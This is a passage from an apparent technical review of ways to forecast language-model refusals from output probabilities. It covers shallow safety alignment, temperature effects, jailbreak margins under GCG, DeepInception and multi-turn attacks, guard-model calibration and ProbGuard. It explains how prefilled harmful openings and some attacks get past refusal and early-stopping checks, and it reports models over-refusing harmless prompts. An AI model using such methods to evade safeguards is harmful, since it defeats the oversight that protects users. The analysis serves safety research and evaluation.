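The opening is informative because safety training has concentrated its effects there. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models from which developers had trained them. They fed both versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B the same harmful answers and measured how far the two output distributions differed at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

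D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), summed over the whole vocabulary,

where p is the chat model's distribution and q is the base model's. D is 0 when the distributions are identical. It was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

A second experiment shows how much the opening of a response can affect the rest. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi, Panda and colleagues started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary writing that a set of instructions rarely follows such an apology.

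They suggest that training goes no further than this shortcut because nothing requires it to. If the first token of a harmful response has a probability of zero, so does the whole response. People who write example responses don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

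As a result, the chat model tends to follow whichever opening it is given. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. They then trained it further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half the cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After this training, the rates fell to 2.8% with five tokens and 4.5% with 40.

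These models are now old, and newer training methods are designed to affect later tokens in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a version that introduces the examples in stages. On 200 unsafe responses, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens more at nearly every position. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training.

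The opening of a response still has a lot of influence on refusal in more recent models. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) changed the decoding of only the first few tokens. Their method runs the model with and without the system prompt in the title to estimate which tokens would be more likely in a refusal. It then makes those tokens more or less likely, depending on how closely the two runs agree. On Qwen3 8B, this cut refusals of harmless prompts from 14.8% to 7.9% on average, while refusals of malicious prompts stayed above 99%.

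Forecasts from the opening tokens may be less reliable when safety training also shapes later tokens, because the model can then start an answer and refuse partway through. Models whose training mainly affects the first few tokens seldom reverse course like this. The effect may be small for ordinary requests that the model refuses, since a more deeply trained model usually refuses those from the start.

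### How sampling temperature changes refusal

The first output distribution can leave room for an answer even when the greedy response is a refusal. Qi, Lyu and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3 8B wrongly refused a harmless question about killing in a video game. The middle row of the table shows the five most probable first tokens. The last row applies a temperature of 2 and assumes that the software discards all other tokens:

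| | "I" | "As" | "It" | "Kill" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60.8% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Temperature 2, five tokens only | 43.5% | 25.4% | 22.4% | 5.2% | 3.6% |

"Sure" becomes about nine times as likely, and a response that starts with it will probably be an answer.

Howard and colleagues sampled responses to prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1.0, between 94.0% and 99.7% of the samples were coherent refusals, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 84.0% to 97.9% at 2.0. Even at 1.0, between 3% and 17% of these prompts had at least one coherent non-refusal among ten samples.

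High temperatures change the wording of refusals much more than they change the decision to refuse. This table covers ten samples for each of the 1,019 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 7B refused under greedy decoding:

| Sampled response | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a known opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
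| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Refusals with a known opening fell by 25 percentage points, but the overall refusal rate fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. If a developer computes refusal mass M at the sampling temperature, M will fall much as the known openings did and make the model look far more willing to answer than it is.

These results also depend on which tokens the software discards before sampling. For Qwen2.5 7B, it sampled from at most the 20 most probable tokens, and often from fewer. With the default settings of Llama 3.1 8B, 99.97% of responses at a temperature of 2.0 were incoherent, so Howard and colleagues used a stricter rule for discarding that model's tokens. A forecast tested under one rule may not hold under a different rule.

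### The margin between compliance and refusal

Howard and colleagues' forecast stops as soon as it recognises an opening. An alternative is to track how strongly the model leans towards refusal at every position. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, do this with a method called Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), which they designed to show how jailbreaks succeed or fail. At each position k of the response, TLO computes

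S(k) = mean compliance logit − mean refusal logit.

Each mean is taken over the ten highest logits among the tokens on a list. The compliance list comes from 21 words and phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and the refusal list comes from 26, such as "I cannot", "Sorry" and "illegal". S(k) is positive when compliance tokens score higher and negative when refusal tokens do. The crossing time is the first position where S(k) is negative.

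On 11 of the 12 combinations of model and attack in the study, the margin averaged over the response predicted whether an attack succeeded better than either mean alone, with an AUC of 0.787 compared with 0.622 for the refusal mean and 0.518 for the compliance mean. The two means are highly correlated across positions (0.979), mostly because all the logits rise and fall together. Subtracting one mean from the other removes any constant added to all the logits, so the margin, unlike the energy score, can be computed from log-probabilities.

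However, TLO weakens its lists by splitting each phrase into tokens and listing them all regardless of order. "I" therefore counts towards refusal because of "I cannot", even in "I'm happy to help", and "can" should count towards both sides because of "You can" and "I can't".

Park and colleagues tested TLO on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B under three attacks. Besides GCG, they used DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, and a multi-turn attack, in which three turns make the topic seem normal before the request. They ran 60 harmful JailbreakBench prompts for each of the 12 model-attack combinations, producing 720 responses, and used Llama Guard 3 to classify which attacks had succeeded.

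The middle column of this table gives the AUC for predicting success when all 720 responses are pooled. The last column averages the AUCs of the 12 combinations:

| Statistic | AUC, pooled | AUC, average of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before generation | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Mean margin, first three tokens | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| Mean margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Mean margin, whole response | 0.758 | 0.750 |
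| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Keyword baseline | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The "before generation" margin comes from the same position as the first output distribution, and its AUC for each model is within 0.001 of the first token's. The pooled figures therefore suggest that reading four more positions improves the forecast considerably, raising the AUC from 0.680 to 0.771, and that crossing time is an even better predictor.

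Most of that improvement disappears when each model and attack is evaluated separately. The five-token mean is then only slightly better than the first position, and crossing time is the worst statistic in the table. Pooling can raise an AUC because many of the pairs it compares involve different models or attacks. A score that tends to be higher for Mistral under DeepInception, where 80% of attacks succeeded, than for Llama under GCG, where 8% did, will order many of those pairs correctly. Such differences are less useful to a developer who runs one model, so the last column is closer to what that developer could expect.

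Even that average hides wide variation:

| Model and attack | Successes out of 60 | Margin before generation | First five tokens | Crossing time | Keyword baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GCG | 5 | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.855 |
| Llama, DeepInception | 33 | 0.699 | 0.750 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| Mistral, GCG | 34 | 0.745 | 0.827 | 0.705 | 0.693 |
| Mistral, multi-turn | 3 | 0.737 | 0.708 | 0.570 | 0.947 |
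| Gemma, multi-turn | 11 | 0.700 | 0.696 | 0.528 | 0.510 |
| Qwen, multi-turn | 24 | 0.536 | 0.520 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| Qwen, GCG | 46 | 0.511 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.540 |

The best result, for Llama under GCG, depends on only five successful attacks. For Qwen under GCG, every statistic performs close to chance. The word lists are probably not the only reason, because entropy, which needs no list, also failed to distinguish the successful attacks.

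These tests measure whether the model gives a harmful answer, so an attack can fail without a refusal if the model misunderstands the request or writes a harmless story. The labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 240 responses, deliberately including many on which the automatic judges disagreed, and labeled 108 of them "ambiguous or partial". Llama Guard's labels matched theirs on 102 of the remaining 132. Still, every prompt in the test was harmful, so a score couldn't predict the outcome just by detecting harmful prompts.

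Closed models pose a further problem, because TLO needs the logits of all the listed tokens. When Park and colleagues used only the 20 most probable tokens at each position from Llama 3.1 8B, just 2–3% of the refusal tokens were among them, and the resulting margins barely correlated with the true ones.

### Stopping a response early

Park and colleagues also turned the crossing time into a rule that stops the response and prints a standard refusal if S(k) has not become negative within the first five tokens. The rule cut the average success rate of the attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. DeepInception's success rate fell from 57.9% to 3.3%, and GCG's fell from 43.8% to 18.8%. The rule stopped none of the successful multi-turn attacks on any of the four models.

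The rule raised no false alarms on plain harmless prompts, which is surprising. A model about to explain how to bake bread is unlikely to favour refusal tokens, so one would expect its margin to stay positive and the rule to stop the answer.

The study's appendix does not explain how these prompts escape the rule. It says the 0.0% comes from a separate check, but does not give the number of prompts or say how responses whose margin never becomes negative were treated. Harmless answers may cross zero within five tokens for reasons unrelated to refusal, which is plausible given the common tokens on the lists. The rule would then work, but an early crossing would not help predict refusal, because harmless answers would have one too. Alternatively, the rule may exempt responses that never cross, in which case an attack that kept the margin positive throughout would get past it.

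The rule was much less accurate on harmless requests placed inside an attack template. It stopped 46.0% of them, so it responds to the template as well as to the harm. Adding a gate, so that a response is stopped only if the margin before generation was also below 6.3, reduced this share to 12.6%. However, attack success then fell by only 17.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 without the gate.

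The gate removed all false alarms on Gemma and Qwen but almost none on Mistral, where they fell only from 45.6% to 44.4%. The gate used the same threshold for every model, although the scale of the margins differed between models. Harmless requests in a template had an average initial margin above 12 on Qwen but between 3.1 and 5.3 on Mistral, so most of Mistral's were probably below the threshold of 6.3. A separate threshold for each model might work better, but Park and colleagues do not report one.

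### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model can begin its thinking with words such as "Okay, the user is asking" whether it goes on to refuse or answer, so following the first five or ten tokens does little to predict which it will do. Most of the evidence so far avoids this problem because it comes from models run with thinking turned off. Howard and colleagues disabled thinking on all the models that had it, as did Qi, Lyu and colleagues on Qwen3 8B. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty thinking block.

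A small calculation shows how far such a test can be off. Let c be one of the many chains of thought a model could write, p(c) its probability and r(c) the chance of a refusal after it. Then

chance of refusal = Σ p(c) · r(c), summed over all possible chains.

A test with an empty block measures r for the empty chain, which the model might almost never produce in normal use. Suppose the model refuses 95% of the time without thinking. With thinking, it might conclude in 70% of its chains that the request is forbidden, and then refuse 95% of the time. In the other 30%, it might find an innocent reading and refuse only 5% of the time. The true chance of refusal is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

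Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found differences in this direction in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They studied reasoning models that often answer harmful requests. Two of these, small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful responses to about a third of the JailbreakBench prompts. The models refused more often when the researchers cut the thinking short and made them answer directly. For such models, a test with an empty thinking block would overestimate refusal.

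To find out when the refusal was lost, Yin and colleagues trained a probe to recognise refusals from the models' internal activations and applied it at every token from the prompt to the end of the thinking. In the poorly protected models, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the thinking and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the thinking and are nearly the same every time. In models with better safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, the score dropped little or not at all at the end, and sometimes rose.

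The high scores may partly reflect harmful topics rather than an impending refusal, because the probe was trained on refusals of AdvBench requests and answers to ordinary chat. If so, the models' activations reflected the harmful topic throughout, and only those at the final tokens reflected how the models would respond to it. Either way, a score from the middle of the thinking would have been misleading for these models. Yin and colleagues measured activations, and output distributions at that point would probably be even less informative, since they mostly reflect how the current sentence will continue.

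The safest forecast therefore uses the first distribution after the thinking ends. By then the model has done most of its computation, so the forecast saves only the computation needed to write the answer. The forecast also applies only to that chain of thought. To estimate how often the model refuses a prompt, a developer would have to sample several chains and average the results.

### Refusals that begin partway through an answer

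Any forecast based on the opening tokens misses responses that start as an answer and then decline. Howard and colleagues found 31 such responses (0.36%) among the 8,512 greedy refusals of their seven models. Two language models classified how the responses opened, and a researcher settled the disagreements. All but one of the 31 came from Llama 3.1 8B and two small Gemma 4 models. A typical Gemma response begins with an offer to help with the task, followed by a statement that the model has to follow safety guidelines and then a statement that it cannot create the content.

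In 29 of the 31 cases, the model declined before it had provided anything the user asked for. The median refusal began 22 tokens into the response, and all but one began within 64 tokens. Reading only the first five or ten positions would therefore miss most of them. Reading 64 would catch nearly all of them, but in many cases it would take as much computation as generating the full refusal.

The true share of late refusals could be higher, because the responses ended after 128 tokens and the count misses any refusal that would have come later. The prompts were also single requests without tools or long documents. An agent working on a long task may come across a reason to refuse that was not in the prompt, and the distribution at the start of its work could not reveal it.

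A developer who wants to catch late refusals could check the response at intervals instead of following every token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tests this for detecting harmful content by inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reading the model's activations there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart as they grew longer, but the difference was much clearer at the inserted tokens than at the last token the model had written. The method detects harm from activations and doesn't forecast refusal, but the result suggests that the output distribution just after an inserted turn marker, where the model could begin a sentence with "I cannot", may be more informative than one in the middle of a sentence.

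## Whether a score can be read as a probability

Most of the tests so far measured how well a score ranks prompts by likelihood of refusal. A ranking is enough to send the top 5% of prompts to a reviewer, but a developer needs calibrated probabilities to estimate how many of tomorrow's prompts the model will refuse, or to decide whether a refusal is likely enough to justify switching to another model. If the probabilities are calibrated, the model will refuse about 80% of the prompts with a forecast of 0.8.

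### Ranking without calibration, and the reverse

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu had six general-purpose models decide whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of text as unsafe. Each model chose between two lettered options, and the probability of the chosen letter served as its confidence. OLMo 2 7B was better calibrated than Gemma 2 9B, with an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.127 against 0.168. But Gemma's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Keeping only the half of the items on which each model was most confident cut Gemma's error rate from 17.3% to 8.4% and OLMo's from 32.2% to 24.7%.

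Moderation models can also rank or classify well while giving poor probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe examples well but had a high expected calibration error (ECE), and it made many of its errors with more than 90% confidence. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 but an ECE of 0.349 on prompts that included jailbreaks.

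These confidences are about whether text is safe. Jain and colleagues trained a special refusal token, whose probability is more relevant to predicting refusal. Because this probability may not be perfectly calibrated, they try many thresholds and measure the refusal rate at each.

### Why a refusal mass of 0.8 is not an 80% refusal rate

Refusal mass M is the probability that the response opens with a word on the list, which can differ from the probability of a refusal. In each row of this table M is 0.8, and a single problem moves the refusal rate away from 80%:

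| Problem | Example | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous opening | "I" has a probability of 0.8, but a quarter of the responses that open with it are answers | 60% |
| Incomplete list | "Unfortunately" is not on the list, has a probability of 0.15 and always leads to a refusal | 95% |
| Later reversal | A tenth of the responses that open with a refusal go on to do the whole task | 72% |
| Greedy decoding | Five refusal words have a probability of 0.16 each, and "Sure" has 0.2 | 0% |

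In the last row, "Sure" is the most probable single token, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Sampling at a temperature below 1 also favors the most probable token, but less strongly. If all but two tokens have negligible probability and the refusal word has a probability of 0.8, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises it to 0.88.

Multiple-choice tests show how much a short list of tokens can miss. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models survey questions and took the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's choice. One of the letters stood for declining to answer. They compared the letter chosen this way with the choice in the model's written response. The two differed on up to 66.2% of questions for Llama 2 7B, but on only 13.3% for the largest Llama 2 model. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, because a model that declines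 in its own words may not begin with any of the letters. These models are old, and M uses words that open real refusals instead of option letters, but both methods ignore tokens that are not on their lists.

Some refusals don't involve the model's output distribution. When *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* put 7,664 prompts to Anthropic's Opus 5, a separate input classifier blocked 794 of them, and the model refused another 790. A perfectly calibrated forecast of Opus 5's output would therefore have predicted only about half of the refusals that users saw.

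### Counting refusals in repeated samples

The direct check is to sample many responses to each prompt, label each one as a refusal or not, and compare the share of refusals with the score. The responses have to be generated with the decoding settings, system prompt and model version that the developer will use. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) estimates refusal probabilities this way for factual questions, using 100 responses per question at temperature 1.

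The number of responses limits how precise the estimate can be. If the true refusal rate is r, the share of refusals among n independent responses has a standard error of

√(r(1 − r)/n).

For r = 0.8, the standard error is 0.18 with five responses, 0.10 with 16 and 0.04 with 100. Rare outcomes are even harder to estimate. If ten responses contain no refusal, the true rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and a hundred responses without one only lower that limit to 3%. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* about unsafe answers, which may occur once in a million responses and so not appear in a sample of ten. They also warn that responses are not always independent, for example when a chat service regenerates an answer based partly on the earlier attempt.

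Estimating ECE alone doesn't require more than one response per prompt. With enough prompts, single responses will show whether the model refuses about 80% of those with a forecast of 0.8. But they can't show whether the model refuses each of 100 such prompts 80% of the time or always refuses 80 of them and never refuses the other 20, because both give about 80 refusals. A better predictor could get every prompt right in the second case, but no predictor could improve on 0.8 in the first, because each outcome depends on the random draw.

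Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, provides evidence on which situation is more common. He gave four open models 876 harmful prompts and drew five responses to each at four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five responses did not all get the same label:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
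|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

Even at a temperature of 1.0, at least three quarters of the prompts got the same label five times. Many of the disagreements are between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen pooled all 20 responses to each prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts had more than one label, but only 11.4% did if partial compliance counted as refusal.

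The share of prompts with mixed labels depends heavily on how many responses the researcher draws for each. A prompt that the model refuses 98% of the time has about a 10% chance of mixed labels in five responses and a 33% chance in 20. Mixed labels therefore don't mean the refusal rate is near one half.

The uncertain prompts cluster by topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found 112 requests that seemed to concern copyrighted material. On average, the most common label covered only 57% of the 20 responses to each request. For 15 requests about self-harm, it covered 99%. A forecast near 0.5 could be accurate for many of the copyright requests, but for the self-harm requests it would nearly always mean that the predictor lacks information.

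Even at a temperature of 0, Qwen2.5 7B wrote five identical responses to only 17.6% of the prompts. Larsen attributes the variation to rounding in the graphics processors, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also found that 12% to 58% of greedy responses repeated exactly from run to run, and that the refusal label changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Some of the variation in labels comes from the judge rather than the model, since Larsen's judge gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen2.5 responses.

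All four of Larsen's models are small. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* searched a pool of 7,664 prompts for ones that newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. It found between 9 and 144 per model. More than three quarters of the pool was harmless, though, and models answer most harmless prompts every time.

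### ProbGuard: training on sampled frequencies

Repeated sampling can also provide the target for training a predictor. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to forecast whether a response that has just begun will be unsafe. The language model writes the first few tokens, called the prefix, and then generates 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 1.0. A small judge model, *CalibEval*, labels each continuation as safe or unsafe. If it labels 12 of the 16 as unsafe, the training target for that prefix is 0.75.

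ProbGuard's input keeps some of the information in the output distributions. At each position, it takes the 50 most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and computes

z = Σ p(t) · e(t), summed over those 50 tokens,

where e(t) is the embedding of token t, the list of numbers that represents the token inside ProbGuard. If "I" has a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, z lies between their two embeddings, somewhat closer to that of "I". ProbGuard, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B, reads the user's prompt followed by one such vector per position, and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

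This number does not forecast refusal, because a refusal, a harmless answer and a confused reply to a dangerous request all count as safe. The same procedure could forecast refusals if the judge labelled refusals, but Huang and colleagues did not test that.

ProbGuard was compared with 13 other methods, including moderation models, probes and asking a model for its own estimate, on three target models and three sets of prompts. After ten tokens, ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and prompt set, and the lowest ECE in eight. Its average Brier score was 79.6% lower than the next best method's, Qwen3Guard-stream, and its average ECE was 71.9% lower. The Brier score here is the squared difference between the forecast and the share of sampled answers that were unsafe, not between the forecast and a single outcome. For a prefix that leads to an unsafe answer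 half the time, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0 under this version and 0.25 under the usual one, so these scores look better than Brier scores from other studies.

The comparison favours ProbGuard, because the other methods were mostly built for a different job. A moderation model that labels ten harmless-looking words as safe may be right about those words, but it scores badly if most continuations are unsafe. A comparison of three kinds of input is therefore more informative about output distributions. Huang and colleagues trained versions of ProbGuard on Qwen3 8B that read either the tokens in the prefix, the target model's internal activations or the output distributions. On the PKU set of prompts, the results were:

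| Method | Qwen3 8B, Brier | Qwen3 8B, ECE | Llama 3 8B, Brier | Llama 3 8B, ECE | Gemma 2 9B, Brier | Gemma 2 9B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 0.1151 | 0.0979 | 0.1919 | 0.1802 | 0.0101 | 0.0088 |
| ProbGuard, plain tokens | 0.0159 | 0.0179 | 0.0286 | 0.0409 | 0.0055 | 0.0058 |
| ProbGuard, activations | 0.0886 | 0.0290 | – | – | – | – |
| ProbGuard, distributions | 0.0141 | 0.0249 | 0.0227 | 0.0275 | 0.0043 | 0.0070 |

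On Qwen3 8B, switching from Qwen3Guard-stream to plain tokens lowers the Brier score by 0.0992, and adding the distributions lowers it by another 0.0018. About 98% of the improvement therefore comes before the distributions are added, most likely from training on sampled frequencies. Adding the distributions worsens the ECE on Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They help more on Llama 3 8B, where they cut the Brier score by a fifth and the ECE by a third, so they may make the predictor easier to transfer to other models.

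Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the target. When Huang and colleagues compared targets based on 16 continuations with targets based on 128, the typical difference was 0.071. Even a perfect forecast of the underlying rate would therefore have a Brier score of about 0.005 (0.071 squared) on Qwen3 8B.

ProbGuard also reads the prompt, and the comparison doesn't include a version that reads only the prompt, so it is unclear how much even the first ten tokens contribute. Related models rely on the prompt a good deal. Liu, Huang and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge responses that were just a single space. It gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the prompt was safe and 16% when the prompt was unsafe.

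The accuracy of the targets depends on the judge, CalibEval, which wrongly labelled 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe, measured against the dataset's own labels. If it makes such errors at random, a prompt that never produces an unsafe answer gets an average target of about 0.06. ProbGuard learns to match these targets, and the tests use the same judge, so a low ECE means agreement with CalibEval. On the same labels, GPT-5 wrongly labelled 41.4% of safe responses as unsafe, which suggests that the judges differ widely in what they count as unsafe.

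The 5.8% is not ProbGuard's own false positive rate. Its main results don't include how often it would stop a response to a benign prompt, and its 3,000 training prompts were all harmful. The results show that its forecasts are close to the sampled shares on average, but they omit AUC, so they don't show how well it separates risky prefixes from safe ones.

### How base rates change the meaning of an alarm

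False alarms matter so much because most prompts are benign. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Single Pass Detection, the jailbreak detector that reads five output distributions, caught 93.7% of attacks on Vicuna 13B and flagged 11.8% of benign prompts. With those rates, 100,000 prompts would produce the following alarms:

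| Share of prompts that are attacks | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 46,850 | 5,900 | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,370 | 10,620 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 937 | 11,682 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 11,788 | 0.8% |

The detector and its AUC are the same in every row. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) criticises earlier work for reporting instability rates without calculating how many incidents to expect at realistic volumes, and this table shows why that calculation is useful.

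Base rates affect predicted probabilities as well as alarms. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, and it is perfectly calibrated on such a mixture. A forecast of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1. If the model refuses only 2% of prompts in ordinary use, the odds of refusal before looking at the score are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 4/49, a probability of about 0.075. (This assumes that refused prompts still have the same spread of scores as before, and that answered prompts do too.)

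A forecast that gives the correct refusal rate for every individual prompt needs no correction when the mixture of prompts changes. Refusal mass (M) would have this property if its word list were perfect and no response switched between refusing and complying partway through. In practice, it may be right only on average. For example, blunt requests for malware and requests for cover letters might both have an M of 0.8, while the model refuses all of the former and 60% of the latter. With equal numbers of each, M is perfectly calibrated. If nine in ten of these prompts are cover letter requests, the refusal rate falls to 64% while M stays at 0.8.

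### Recalibrating on held-out data

A developer can often correct a miscalibrated score with labelled responses that played no part in building it. One simple method takes the log-odds of refusal mass, L = ln(M/(1 − M)), and fits

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bL))),

choosing a and b so that q matches the observed refusals as closely as possible. If the fit gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, an M of 0.8 becomes a forecast of 0.55. As long as b is positive, the order of the prompts stays the same, so recalibration can't improve a score that ranks prompts badly.

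Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 0 and b is 1/T. It corrects scores that are too extreme, but not scores that are consistently too high or too low. M has this second problem when common answers open with "I". Dividing all the logits in the vocabulary by T before computing M is a different operation, and it can change the ranking of the prompts.

In Hu's experiments, temperature scaling worked well on new items from the same mixture of datasets. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items and measured the expected calibration error on the other half. Scaling reduced the error from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral 7B and from 0.368 to 0.118 for Llama 3.1 8B. The best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0, so the raw confidences were far too high. At T = 9, a confidence of 0.9999 becomes 0.74. Scaling did not change the decisions, so Llama still flagged 85% of the benign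 texts.

### When recalibration lapses

The correction is much less reliable on other kinds of prompts. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of six moderation models on XSTest, then applied it to six other sets of prompts. The last two columns average their results over those six sets:

| Moderation model | ECE on XSTest, before | After | ECE on other prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
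| Llama Guard | 0.205 | 0.094 | 0.298 | 0.291 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.122 | 0.111 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.139 | 0.115 | 0.165 | 0.169 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.235 | 0.187 | 0.226 | 0.235 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.186 | 0.114 | 0.225 | 0.235 |
| WildGuard | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.160 | 0.156 |

Every model improved on the data used for fitting, the first Llama Guard by more than half. On the other prompts the gains were tiny, and three of the six models got slightly worse. Liu, Huang and colleagues also tried a method that measures the model's bias on an empty input and so needs no labelled data. It lowered the average ECE on prompts for most models but raised WildGuard's from 0.144 to 0.241.

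Recalibrating a refusal score on direct requests doesn't show a developer how the score behaves on jailbreaks. Research on out-of-distribution detection gives a reason to expect failures there. An image classifier trained only on animals and vehicles was 99% confident about a photograph of a house number. Held-out photographs of animals and vehicles could not have revealed this error, because the classifier's high confidence was usually justified on them.

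A recalibration can also fail when the model changes. The best temperature for one of Hu's models was more than three times that for another. WildGuard's ECE for judging responses to jailbreaks ranged from 0.092 for responses written by Qwen to 0.373 for those written by Koala. Even new versions of the same model can behave differently. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's refusals separate risky biology prompts from benign ones, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors.

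In the same study, Weidener and colleagues gave five models 36 biology prompts under four alternative system prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. A forecast could still work across system prompts if refusal mass rose and fell with the refusal rate, but first-token probabilities and written responses don't always change together. When Wang, Ma and colleagues added an example question with the answer "C" to their instructions, the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers remained more evenly spread.

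Recalibration can't correct the score when the word list is in English and the model refuses in Spanish. M is then close to zero, so the fitted curve gives the refusal rate the developer found for English prompts with M near zero, which is probably low. *ProbGuard* advises further validation for other languages and notes that its results depend on the target model, its tokenizer and the decoding method.

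A developer can check whether a recalibration still holds by labelling a random sample of recent responses and comparing the number of refusals with the sum of the forecasts. Suppose the forecasts for 500 responses add up to 40 and the judge labels 70 of them as refusals. If the forecasts were correct, the count would have a standard deviation of at most √40, or about 6.3, so an excess of 30 is very unlikely to be chance.

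## Comparison with activations, self-prediction and the text itself

A developer can predict a refusal without using output probabilities. A probe (a small classifier) can use the model's internal activations, which the model computes in the same run as the first output distribution. The developer can also ask the model whether it would refuse, or classify the wording of the request without running the model. Output probabilities are worth using only if they are more accurate than these alternatives, need less computation or are easier to get.

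### What the output layer keeps

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, also called blocks. After each block, every token has its own list of numbers, its activations. Qwen3 1.7B has 28 blocks, and each list has 2,048 numbers. The output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the final list:

z(t) = Σ w(t, i) · h(i), summed over the 2,048 activations h(i).

This model has far more logits than activations because its vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens. Anyone with all the logits and the weights could normally work out the activations, so computing the logits from the activations loses very little information.

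More information is lost before and after the model converts its final activations into probabilities. The last blocks mainly prepare the prediction of the next word, so they may drop information about the rest of the response that earlier blocks contained. After the conversion, reducing the distribution to refusal mass or entropy discards most of its detail, as does an interface that returns only the 20 most probable tokens.

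*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a signal that fades before reaching the output. Adding a direction associated with harm to a multilingual model's activations at layer 10 raised the log-probability of refusal tokens by 1.7 at that layer. The increase was gone at the output, where the log-probability was −39.7 with the added direction and −38.4 without it. Yet adding the same direction at every step of the response brought back many refusals. A signal can therefore affect whether a model refuses without appearing in the first output distribution. Because the experiment altered the activations artificially, it doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary prompts.

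### Probes trained on activations

A linear probe predicts refusal from the activations at one layer, usually those of the prompt's last token:

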